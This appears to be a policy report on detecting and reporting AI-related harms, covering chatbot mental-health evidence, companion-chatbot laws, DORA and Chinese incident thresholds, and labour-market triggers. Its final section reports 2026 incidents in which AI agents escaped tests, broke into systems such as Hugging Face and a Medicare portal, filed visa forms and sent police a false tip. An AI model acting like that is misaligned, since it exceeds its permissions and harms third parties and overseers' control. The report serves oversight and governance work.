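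Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things. OpenAI counted people with symptoms, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead someone. A share of conversations also can't be converted directly into a share of users. If each user has ten conversations a week, 0.076% of conversations could involve anywhere from 0.076% of users, if the same people have all the affected conversations, to 0.76%, if each has only one.

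### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

Loneliness is easier to study than psychosis because it is common. Gallup surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, "The algorithm will listen but won't save you"). A third had used AI as a companion, and they reported more loneliness than the rest.

This is only a correlation. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) quotes the researchers' warning that lonely people may turn to AI, AI may affect their social lives, or something else may explain both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI companions haven't replaced friends for most young people.

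Studies that follow the same people over time give somewhat better evidence. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (*Psychological Science*, 2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults for a year. Heavier use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted heavier use, according to Moen's *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), an article on an app company's website. The order of events rules out some explanations, but a divorce, for example, could still make someone both lonelier and keener on chatbots. The study did track major life events, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), but it can't have recorded everything that matters.

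Only a randomised experiment can properly test whether chatbots cause changes in their users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a text or voice version and a type of conversation. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. The random assignment supports the claim that the type of conversation caused these differences.

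The same trial's best-known result is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but they chose how much to use it, so the result does not establish that heavier use caused these differences.

In another trial, researchers at the University of British Columbia and their collaborators divided nearly 300 new students into three groups. For two weeks, one group texted a fellow student they didn't know, one chatted with a supportive AI companion, and one wrote a sentence a day in a journal. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) reports that only texting a person measurably reduced loneliness. This is good evidence that the companion didn't help much, but not that it did harm.

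The strongest evidence of harm comes from an experiment in which people stopped using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely than those who stopped for one (p = 0.03), spent more time socialising and met more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after resuming AI use (p = 0.02).

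A p-value of 0.03 means that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if giving up AI had no effect. This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who expect a break from technology to do them good may report feeling better.

The result is surprising because 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, not for company. Participants said that without AI they had asked other people for help with tasks. If that explains the result, a chatbot can make someone lonelier even if it never flatters them, never pretends to be a friend and gives good advice.

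None of these trials could provide much evidence about delusions or suicide. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a trial with 981 people would include, on average, less than one person showing signs of psychosis or mania in any given week. Investigators will probably have to establish cause case by case, from chat logs and medical records.

### What sets off a duty

| Rule | What sets off the duty | Kind of trigger | Status in December 2026 |
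|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation that does significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Ban on a practice | In force since February 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts; a yearly reporting date | Design duty and a count | In force since January 2026; yearly reports begin in July 2027 |
| New York's companion law | A user expresses suicidal thoughts; three hours of continuous use | Design duty | In force since November 2025 |
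| China's rules on human-like chatbots | A launch, a major change or a set number of users | Design duty and a count | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold | Tests show that a model is dangerously manipulative | Capability threshold | Company policy since September 2025 |

None of the five appears to require companies to report a particular user's death or breakdown to an authority. The EU's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models do require such reports if a model may have led to the harm.

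Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the person takes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The provider need not have intended the distortion, because the Act covers a technique's effect as well as its objective. A separate ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

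The ban is hard to apply to the goodbye messages in the audit. An app that makes a user feel guilty for leaving may well have manipulated them, but ten more minutes of chat is hardly significant harm. If the app does this every night until the user is too tired to work, the case for significant harm is much stronger. But no single message would then be the violation, so a regulator would need months of records to prove that one occurred.

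California's SB 243 forbids companies from offering a companion chatbot unless they have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referring users in crisis to a helpline. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

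From July 1, 2027, companies must also report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their procedures and giving the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data. The number of referrals is hard to interpret because it depends both on how many users express suicidal thoughts and on how often the app refers them to help. Suppose two apps each have 15,000 such users in a year. If one refers 90% of them to a helpline and the other refers 20%, they will report 13,500 and 3,000 referrals respectively, and anyone who reads the number as a measure of danger will think the second app is safer.

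An earlier version of the bill would have required better figures. Companies would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to a California Legislature analysis. The second figure would have measured the chatbot's conduct instead of users' distress. That version also required regular independent audits. The final law requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't require them to report the measurements.

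New York's law on AI companions requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Chatbots must also remind both adults and minors that they aren't talking to a human, once every three hours of continuous use. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. The law doesn't require a yearly report. Compliance with the three-hour rule is easy to check, but the reminder would never reach someone who talks to a chatbot for half an hour six times a day.

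China's rules regulate how a product works in the most detail. According to Latham & Watkins, providers may not design services to replace real social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. They also may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display reminders, including one for every two hours of continuous use. If it detects that someone's life is in danger, it must intervene and contact that person's guardian or emergency contact.

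Providers must also assess a service's safety and send the results to the provincial internet regulator before launch, after a major change, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service, how old they are, and how the provider handles emergencies. A user count is a practical trigger because the company knows it and doesn't have to decide whether anyone has been harmed. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

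After China released its draft rules in late 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that their impact would depend on whether they covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final rules exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. This limits the regulatory burden but leaves out the everyday use that Zhao and colleagues linked to loneliness.

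Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, such that severe harm could reasonably be expected. If a model crossed it, the company would have to review its safeguards. Unlike the four sets of laws, the threshold can apply before anyone uses the model. But it covers only harm on a severe scale, so a companion app that isolated a thousand people from their families would probably fall far below it.

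### Whether persuasion and attachment are harms at all

People often change one another's minds and grow attached to one another, usually without harm. A chatbot can also change someone's behaviour for the better, for example by persuading a smoker to quit. In a poll by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 59% of people who use AI for companionship agreed that it gives them the support they need. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

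Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They don't count a change in behaviour, or deference to a chatbot, as a harm in itself. They give the example of a navigator who gets GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars. The navigator has lost a skill but can still act on their own values.

The objection seems right about incident reports. If every strong attachment counted as an incident, OpenAI's rate would imply more than a million incidents a week, and many of the people involved would object to being counted. The objection is less convincing as a reason to ignore the subject. Users' satisfaction is weak evidence that they are unharmed, given that Claude's users preferred the conversations with more potential for harm. Even in the poll of companion users, more than a third said their chatbot agrees with them too much, and a majority expected AI to deepen isolation and loneliness.

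One solution is to require some further loss, as the EU does with "significant harm" and OpenAI does with attachment "at the expense of" the rest of someone's life. But the company can't see the rest of someone's life. It knows that a user sends 200 messages a day, but not that she has stopped answering her sister's calls. To learn that, it would have to ask her, or a regulator would have to pay for surveys and trials like Zhao and colleagues'. Such surveys and trials would also identify people who have no attachment to a chatbot but have stopped asking anyone else for help.

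## Economic and social destabilisation: EU finance rules and China's framework

Economic and social destabilisation is damage to things a whole population depends on, such as banks, jobs and reliable news. A researcher can ask a chatbot user whether she has become lonelier, but damage to a labour market has to be detected from records, so detection depends on who keeps them.

| Harm | Example | How fast it develops | Who would probably notice first |
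|---|---|---|---|
| Failure in finance | A faulty trading or credit model | Minutes to days | The bank or exchange |
| Job loss | Employers stop hiring junior staff | Months to years | Payroll firms and statistics offices |
| Concentrated power | Most banks depend on the same few AI suppliers | Years | Supervisors, if they ask banks for lists of suppliers |
| Eroded trust in information | Voters stop believing genuine recordings | Years | Survey researchers |
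| Disorder | A fake video starts a riot | Hours, often after years of grievance | Police |

Some of these harms start at a known moment. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The software was ordinary automation, but an AI trading system could fail just as suddenly.

Other harms are standing conditions, or continue without a clear start. One event can also involve both kinds. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) describes a deepfake video that appeared before Ireland's 2025 presidential election and falsely claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The video was easy to date and came down after people reported it, and Connolly won. It may also have made some voters less willing to believe real videos, but no platform has a record of that effect.

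### Evidence on jobs and finance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), classes about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones as "exposed", meaning that AI can do or help with some of their tasks. Exposed jobs won't necessarily be lost, and the report cites studies of Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment.

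Some groups of workers have done worse. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that freelance demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. In the US occupations most exposed to AI, employment of young workers has fallen since late 2022, while employment of older workers has held steady or grown. Highly exposed British companies have slowed hiring, especially of junior staff.

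In the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This is compatible with the national studies. If these young workers made up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment would lower total employment by 0.26%, too little to stand out from ordinary fluctuations.

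Work can also get worse without anyone losing a job, which a count of layoffs would miss. Liu Xing, Zhang Haotian and Tian Xuan studied Chinese job advertisements from 2014 to 2024. When a company's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, the share of its openings for flexible staff, such as temporary workers, was 1.13 percentage points higher. Exposed companies advertised fewer full-time jobs and more flexible jobs for people with little education and experience.

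All of these studies describe the effects of older systems. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. By November, Qiao and colleagues were charting agents' success on much longer tasks. The testers warn of high uncertainty beyond 16 hours, and the chart requires only a 50% success rate. The lack of an effect on total employment in the older data is therefore weak evidence about the next few years.

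There is less evidence on finance. The 2026 safety report has no section on financial stability, whereas the 2025 edition had one on market concentration and single points of failure. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of financial firms in the UK were using AI, and that outside suppliers provided a third of the uses. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance. The obstacles it named included missing data and the lack of a standard taxonomy.

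These figures describe dependence on AI, and no one has yet traced a major financial crisis to it. That dependence might still start one, because if many banks use the same supplier's model, they can all make the same mistake at the same time.

### How analysts put a price on disruption

Analysts often compare different harms, such as a blackout and a market crash, by converting them into money. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) used economic impact as a proxy for severity when they plotted 12 scenarios in a study of loss of control over AI. They separated the mildest scenarios from the others with a threshold from the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment, which identifies events serious enough to matter nationally. That threshold was $100 million for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes.

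Power cuts are among the easiest disruptions to price. Economists estimate the value of lost load, which is what a unit of electricity is worth to customers who unexpectedly go without it. In 2013, the consultancy London Economics put this value at £16,940 per megawatt-hour for British households and small businesses at peak times on winter weekdays.

On 9 August 2019, a power cut hit about 1.1 million customers in Great Britain. The networks disconnected roughly 931 megawatts of demand and restored all of it within 45 minutes. The cost, assuming that everyone was cut off for the full 45 minutes, was:

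931 MW × 0.75 hours × £16,940 = about £11.8 million

That was roughly $14 million at the time, well below the US threshold. The figure is probably too high for the electricity itself, since the power cut happened in summer and many customers got their supply back sooner. But it leaves out much of the disruption. Some trains shut down and could not restart until a technician arrived, which stranded passengers long after the power was back.

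An assessor could estimate the cost of an AI failure on the grid in the same way, although AI did not cause that power cut. The method is far less useful for social harm, because confidence in an election has no price that people can be asked about, as electricity does. An assessor who ranks risks only by cost will therefore tend to put lost trust near the bottom, however important it is.

### DORA's test for a major incident

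The European Union has a detailed reporting trigger for sudden economic disruption in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event, or a series of linked events, that compromises the security of a company's information technology systems and harms its data or services. Security includes the integrity of data, so an incident doesn't require a hacker. The definition doesn't mention AI, but a faulty update to a bank's credit model can qualify.

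Companies have to report "major" incidents to their financial supervisor. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772, an incident is major only if it affects a critical service, such as one that requires a licence. It must also either involve a malicious break-in that could lead to data loss, or cross the thresholds for at least two of six criteria.

Suppose a Dutch bank uses an AI model to decide online loan applications. The service has 900,000 clients and handles 5,000 applications a day. At 8 a.m. on Tuesday 9 March 2027, the bank installs an update that makes the model misread the incomes of people who are paid weekly. The model wrongly rejects 150 of them. The bank notices at 2 p.m. on Wednesday and restores the old model two hours later. It would have earned about €300 on each loan, so it has lost about €45,000.

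| Criterion | Threshold | The bank's incident | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of average daily transactions, among other tests | 150 clients, and 3% of a day's applications | No |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a system that supports an important function | 32 hours, with no downtime | Yes |
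| Countries | Effects in at least two member states | Netherlands only | No |
| Cost | More than €100,000 | €45,000 | No |
| Data | Damage to data that harms the business or its compliance with the law | Stored records stayed correct | No |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, or a likely breach of rules or loss of clients | None | No |

The incident meets only one threshold, so the bank doesn't have to report it. If 20 of the rejected applicants had lived in Belgium, it would have met two and become a major incident, even though the total harm was the same. This distinction makes more sense from a supervisor's point of view than from the applicants', because a fault that has already crossed a border may need authorities in several countries to act together.

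A company must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the bank in the Belgian version classified the incident as major at 6 p.m. on Wednesday, it would have until 10 p.m. to tell its supervisor. The company must then send a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the fuller one.

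DORA accounts for differences in firm size better than most frameworks that rely on a single count. A small lender reaches the 10% threshold long before it has 100,000 affected clients, while a very large bank reaches 100,000 first. The €100,000 cost threshold does not adjust for size. A big bank can spend that much on staff time and advisers in a day, so the threshold does little to separate its serious incidents from minor ones.

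### Joining incidents with the same root cause

DORA also has a rule for adding up small incidents. Suppose the Dutch bank's fault returns in June with the next update. This time staff catch it within ten hours, but by then the model has wrongly rejected another 200 people, at a cost of €60,000. The June incident crosses no threshold on its own.

The bank must nonetheless treat the two incidents as one if they happened within six months of each other, have the same apparent root cause, and together pass the test for a major incident. They meet all three conditions, passing the test because the March incident lasted more than 24 hours and the combined cost is €105,000. The bank has to look for such patterns every month, although the smallest companies are exempt.

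The OECD's definition of an incident includes a "series of events" but leaves open what counts as a series. DORA specifies how many events it takes, over what period and what must connect them.

However, the rule combines incidents only within one company. If ten banks bought the same faulty model and each lost €45,000, none would have to report it, although the total would be €450,000. European supervisors can partly make up for this because DORA lets them oversee technology suppliers on which the financial sector depends, and an inspection could find a fault that no bank had to report. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

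DORA is also a poor fit for a model that fails gradually. If rents rise for two years and nobody retrains the credit model, it will approve more and more people who can't repay. The bank may never identify an unplanned event, even if the eventual losses far exceed €100,000. Bank supervisors would probably learn about the problem from the figures on unpaid loans that banks already report regularly.

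### China's three classes of risk

The main Chinese framework covers the slow harms that DORA leaves out. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, the latter according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Both versions use the same three classes of risk. In the table, the examples of inherent and application risks are from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), and the examples of derivative risks are from version 2.0.

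| Class | Where the risk comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data, hardware and supply chains | False output, biased decisions, poisoned training data, a foreign country cutting off the supply of chips |
| Application | The use and misuse of AI | Automated cyberattacks, an AI agent exceeding its permissions, a robot injuring someone |
| Derivative | The effects of AI on society and the environment | Falling demand for labour, shortages of electricity and water, emotional dependence, AI escaping human control |

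Version 2.0 introduced the derivative class. The first version, from 2024, had only a vague sentence about employment. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) contrasts that sentence with the blunter wording of 2.0. Version 2.0, as translated in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), describes capital, technology and data gaining importance while "the value of labor is weakened", which leads to a marked decline in demand for traditional labour.

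TC260 warned in version 2.0 that people can become emotionally dependent on products that imitate human interaction, and that this shapes their behaviour. China has since made binding rules for such chatbots. Version 3.0 also lists emotional dependence and manipulation among the risks of robots that provide company or care.

The passage on social order is the most debatable. TC260 treats AI as a challenge to the "traditional social order" partly because AI upends conventional views on employment, childbirth and education. Unlike a rise in unemployment, which almost any government would call a harm, a change in people's opinions about having children isn't obviously harmful, and a trigger based on it could become a way to police opinion. Sheehan and Singer note that control of politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far. Any country that adds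 "disorder" to a harm taxonomy needs to separate violence and the breakdown of services from protest and social change, which governments may merely dislike.

### How China grades risks

Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework introduced five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on where an organisation uses the AI, how intelligent the system is and how widely the organisation uses it. TC260 keeps these three factors in version 3.0.

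A simple credit model could still rank high because lending is a sensitive use and the bank has millions of customers. But Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system as fairly general, and its drafters want each industry's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading.

The framework's taxonomy includes the risk to employment, but the grading is hard to apply to it because it covers individual systems. An assessor would probably give a low or moderate grade to a customer-service chatbot that replaces 40 people at one company. If 10,000 companies each install one, the chatbots replace 400,000 people, but no single chatbot would warrant the level "extremely serious".

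The framework is also guidance, so it can't oblige anyone to report. In an interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Version 3.0 puts more weight on matching safeguards to the level of risk. An expert quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States does with NIST's. China had already done so for labelling AI-generated content.

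### China's incident levels and deadlines

China's binding duty to report comes from separate measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. Like DORA, they cover AI without singling it out, because they include incidents caused by a defect or fault in software as well as those caused by an attack. An incident reaches a given level if it meets any one of several tests, three of which are shown here.

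| Level | People who lose services such as water, power or transport | People whose personal data leak | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | 10 million | 100 million | 100 million yuan |
| Major | 1 million | 10 million | 20 million yuan |
| Relatively major | 100,000 | 1 million | 5 million yuan (about $700,000) |
| General | Fewer | Fewer | Less |

Network operators must report any incident rated "relatively major" or worse. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and the authority responsible for their industry. Central government bodies have two hours to report, and other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator. If the incident is major or worse, the authority that receives the report must quickly pass it up to the national level, within half an hour for critical infrastructure. Operators who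 don't yet know the cause can report the basic facts first. All operators must send a full review within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

These deadlines are much shorter than the EU AI Act's, but the financial threshold is higher than DORA's. The Dutch bank's combined loss of €105,000 is less than a fifth of the amount that requires a report in China. The Chinese threshold also counts only direct losses. If a failure in a delivery company's dispatch system left 50,000 couriers without work for a day and each lost 200 yuan, their lost wages would total 10 million yuan but might not count towards the 5 million yuan threshold.

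China's guidance recognises the harm of jobs lost when AI works as intended, but its reporting law has no test that would cover it.

### Attempts to count AI layoffs in the United States

In November 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require listed companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off mainly because of AI, how many they had hired or retrained because of it, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill. The department could extend the requirement to some private companies. The bill went to a Senate committee and will lapse if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

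The count of unfilled vacancies is the best part of the bill. Much of the evidence suggests that employers are hiring fewer young people, which a company can do for years without laying anyone off.

New York has tried a simpler method. The federal WARN Act usually requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and New York has a stricter version. In March 2025, the state added a box to its notice form for employers to tick if automation or new technology contributed to the layoffs. Those who tick it are asked whether the technology was AI. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that no employer had yet ticked the box, although Amazon and Goldman Sachs had both filed notices.

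Employers are more willing to cite AI elsewhere. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 US job cuts announced in 2025 that employers attributed to AI, roughly 5% of the year's total. Neither figure is reliable. A company may blame AI to impress investors when the real reason is weak sales, or it may leave the box blank because it fears bad publicity or because several causes overlapped. If a firm cuts 100 jobs after sales fall by 10% and AI makes its staff 10% more productive, there is no single correct way to count how many of those cuts AI caused.

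Under the WARN Act, an employer can't avoid giving notice by splitting a mass layoff into small groups, because the law adds up layoffs at one site over 90 days unless the employer shows that they had separate causes. This resembles DORA's rule on recurring incidents, except that the WARN Act puts the burden of proof on the employer.

### Whether slow economic change can have a trigger

A law can respond to slow economic change, which has no start date, by taking effect when a statistic crosses a threshold. The United States has done this for decades through its Extended Benefits programme. A state pays unemployment benefits for longer, whatever the cause of the job losses, once the rate of insured unemployment averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average for the same weeks in the previous two years.

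The programme also shows how slow change can fail to set off a trigger. If insured unemployment rose from 5% to 5.4% and then to 5.8% over two years, the last figure would be only 12% above the average of the previous two. The rate could keep rising at that pace indefinitely without reaching 120% of that average, because each increase raises the average used in later comparisons. A trigger meant to detect slow harm should therefore compare the present with a fixed year, such as 2022, just before most employers had access to chatbots.

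False alarms are another problem. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money automatically when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. That threshold had matched past recessions closely, but unemployment crossed it in summer 2024 and no recession followed. A false alarm is expensive if the trigger releases billions of dollars, but not if it only obliges a labour ministry to investigate and publish its findings, so governments could set the threshold for an investigation quite low.

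An ordinary survey may be too small to supply the figures. Suppose a statistics office interviews 2,000 people aged 22 to 25 each month, and 10% of them work in highly exposed occupations. The margin of error is about plus or minus 1.3 percentage points, so a 13% fall, from 10% to 8.7%, would be hard to distinguish from chance. Payroll companies and tax authorities hold records on millions of workers and could detect the same fall within months. Job sites can detect a change even earlier from their advertisements, which the Chinese study used.

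None of them can easily tell whether AI was the cause. Bengio and colleagues point out that there is little data on AI use by occupation, especially outside the United States, so most studies rely on estimates of exposure. AI companies know which tasks their customers hand over, but not whether those customers then hire fewer people. A statistics office could get closer to an answer by asking the same employers each year about their AI use and junior hiring than by asking them to assign a cause to each layoff.

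A two-stage design seems most workable. A fall in a published statistic would trigger an investigation, and investigators would consider AI's role only at that second stage. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI use a similar design for dangerous capabilities. Their framework, described in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), has "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. A yellow line for junior employment would not require proof of AI's role, but a red line that imposed duties on particular companies would.

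Concentration of power could have a similar trigger, such as the share of banks that use one supplier's models, because supervisors can demand that figure. A trigger for declining trust in information is harder to set. Surveys can track trust, but people lose trust in the news for many reasons, sometimes rightly. Qiao and colleagues recommend long-term monitoring and early adjustment for harms that accumulate like this. They also assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, so most of those countries would be starting this monitoring without a dependable way to report even sudden failures.

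## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and who was told

In 2026, AI agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acted on other organisations' computers in ways nobody had told them to. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Each case was a separate event that investigators could trace to a particular company's model, unlike gradual harms such as the loss of trust or of junior jobs. These cases should have been easy for a reporting rule to cover, but only one of the seven below is known to have led to a report under an AI law.

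### What the agents did

- OpenAI's agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.
- OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.
- OpenAI's agents made unexpected use of RubyGems, an online registry of software.
- An OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.
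- Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test.
- An Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live US State Department website.
- An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident") covers the Hugging Face, German website and RubyGems cases. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the Medicare and Gemini cases, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the two Anthropic cases.

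| Event | Detection | First notice to an authority | Public disclosure | Duty relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | July | EU AI Office, date unclear | July, by OpenAI | Article 55 of the EU AI Act |
| German website, date unclear | Unclear | No report to the AI Office | By early September | None |
| RubyGems, May | Outside researchers, by 11 September | No formal report, but the AI Office knew by 18 September | 11 September, by the researchers | None |
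| Medicare portal, date unclear | OpenAI, date unclear | Australian government, a month after detection | By late September | None known |
| Gemini, date unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked | None known |
| Visa forms, May to August | Unclear | US government, by October | October, by Anthropic | None known |
| False police tip, July | Late September | Philadelphia police, early October | October, by Anthropic | None known |

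Only these seven cases became public, and there may be many more. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from testing environments may have happened over the summer. *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (Dempsey) cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents. The estimates may differ so much because people disagree about what counts as an incident, which can be anything from an agent opening one forbidden web page to an agent breaking into a company.

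The notices in Philadelphia and Australia were late for different reasons. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false tip, then told the police fairly quickly. A legal deadline of 15 days from discovery would probably have changed nothing, because nearly all the delay came before discovery. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for a month before it told the Australian government, by email to a general public inbox. A deadline would have helped there. OpenAI has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

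The facts of the RubyGems case are in dispute. The researchers who exposed it say the agents tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. A regulator would need the agents' logs to settle the dispute, but no regulator had received a formal report that might have included them.

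### Why California did not require a report

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the Hugging Face hack fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. This is unsurprising, because the hack hurt nobody, and deception by a model is the only SB 53 trigger that does not require harm.

The law doesn't count deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it. That exclusion might not have applied to OpenAI's agents, because they escaped during an internal test of their cybersecurity skills, which isn't obviously a test of deception. But breaking through a technical barrier doesn't necessarily involve deceiving anyone. The case for a report would have been much stronger if the agents had hidden what they were doing from OpenAI's monitors.

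Fischer and Presta find that no escape so far has clearly met California's definition. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so if the Hugging Face hack happened again in 2027, it would probably not have to be reported in any of the three states.

### Whether EU law required a report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the EU's AI Office, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts it had to. Fischer and Presta also think the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the hack, because the hack caused none of the kinds of harm the Act lists.

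They cite a legal analysis in Lawfare, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), for the view that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face incident. But the analysis concludes that the incident was reportable and that future incidents may not be.

The answer depends mainly on how widely one reads the Act's four kinds of harm. A break-in could count as serious harm to property if "property" includes data and computer systems. It could also breach EU law protecting fundamental rights, which include data protection, if the agents reached people's personal data. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. Under the rights-based reading, two otherwise identical break-ins could have different legal results if one server held customers' names and the other only software.

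The European Commission has said in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The guidance isn't binding, but OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches. Although the Act is unclear, staying silent would have been unwise, and OpenAI was right to report.

OpenAI did not file reports on RubyGems or the German website. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) puts the website case below the Act's threshold, which seems correct on the known facts. Filling someone's website with agents' messages is a nuisance to its owner but hard to call serious harm to property. Euractiv infers from OpenAI's choices that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty fairly narrowly. The Commission had already warned the industry in early September to take incident reporting seriously.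 On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

Another dispute is whether the Act applies to these tests. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that reaches the open internet is in the real world, but the Act describes real-world testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an escape is unplanned. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research, even if the research itself is exempt.

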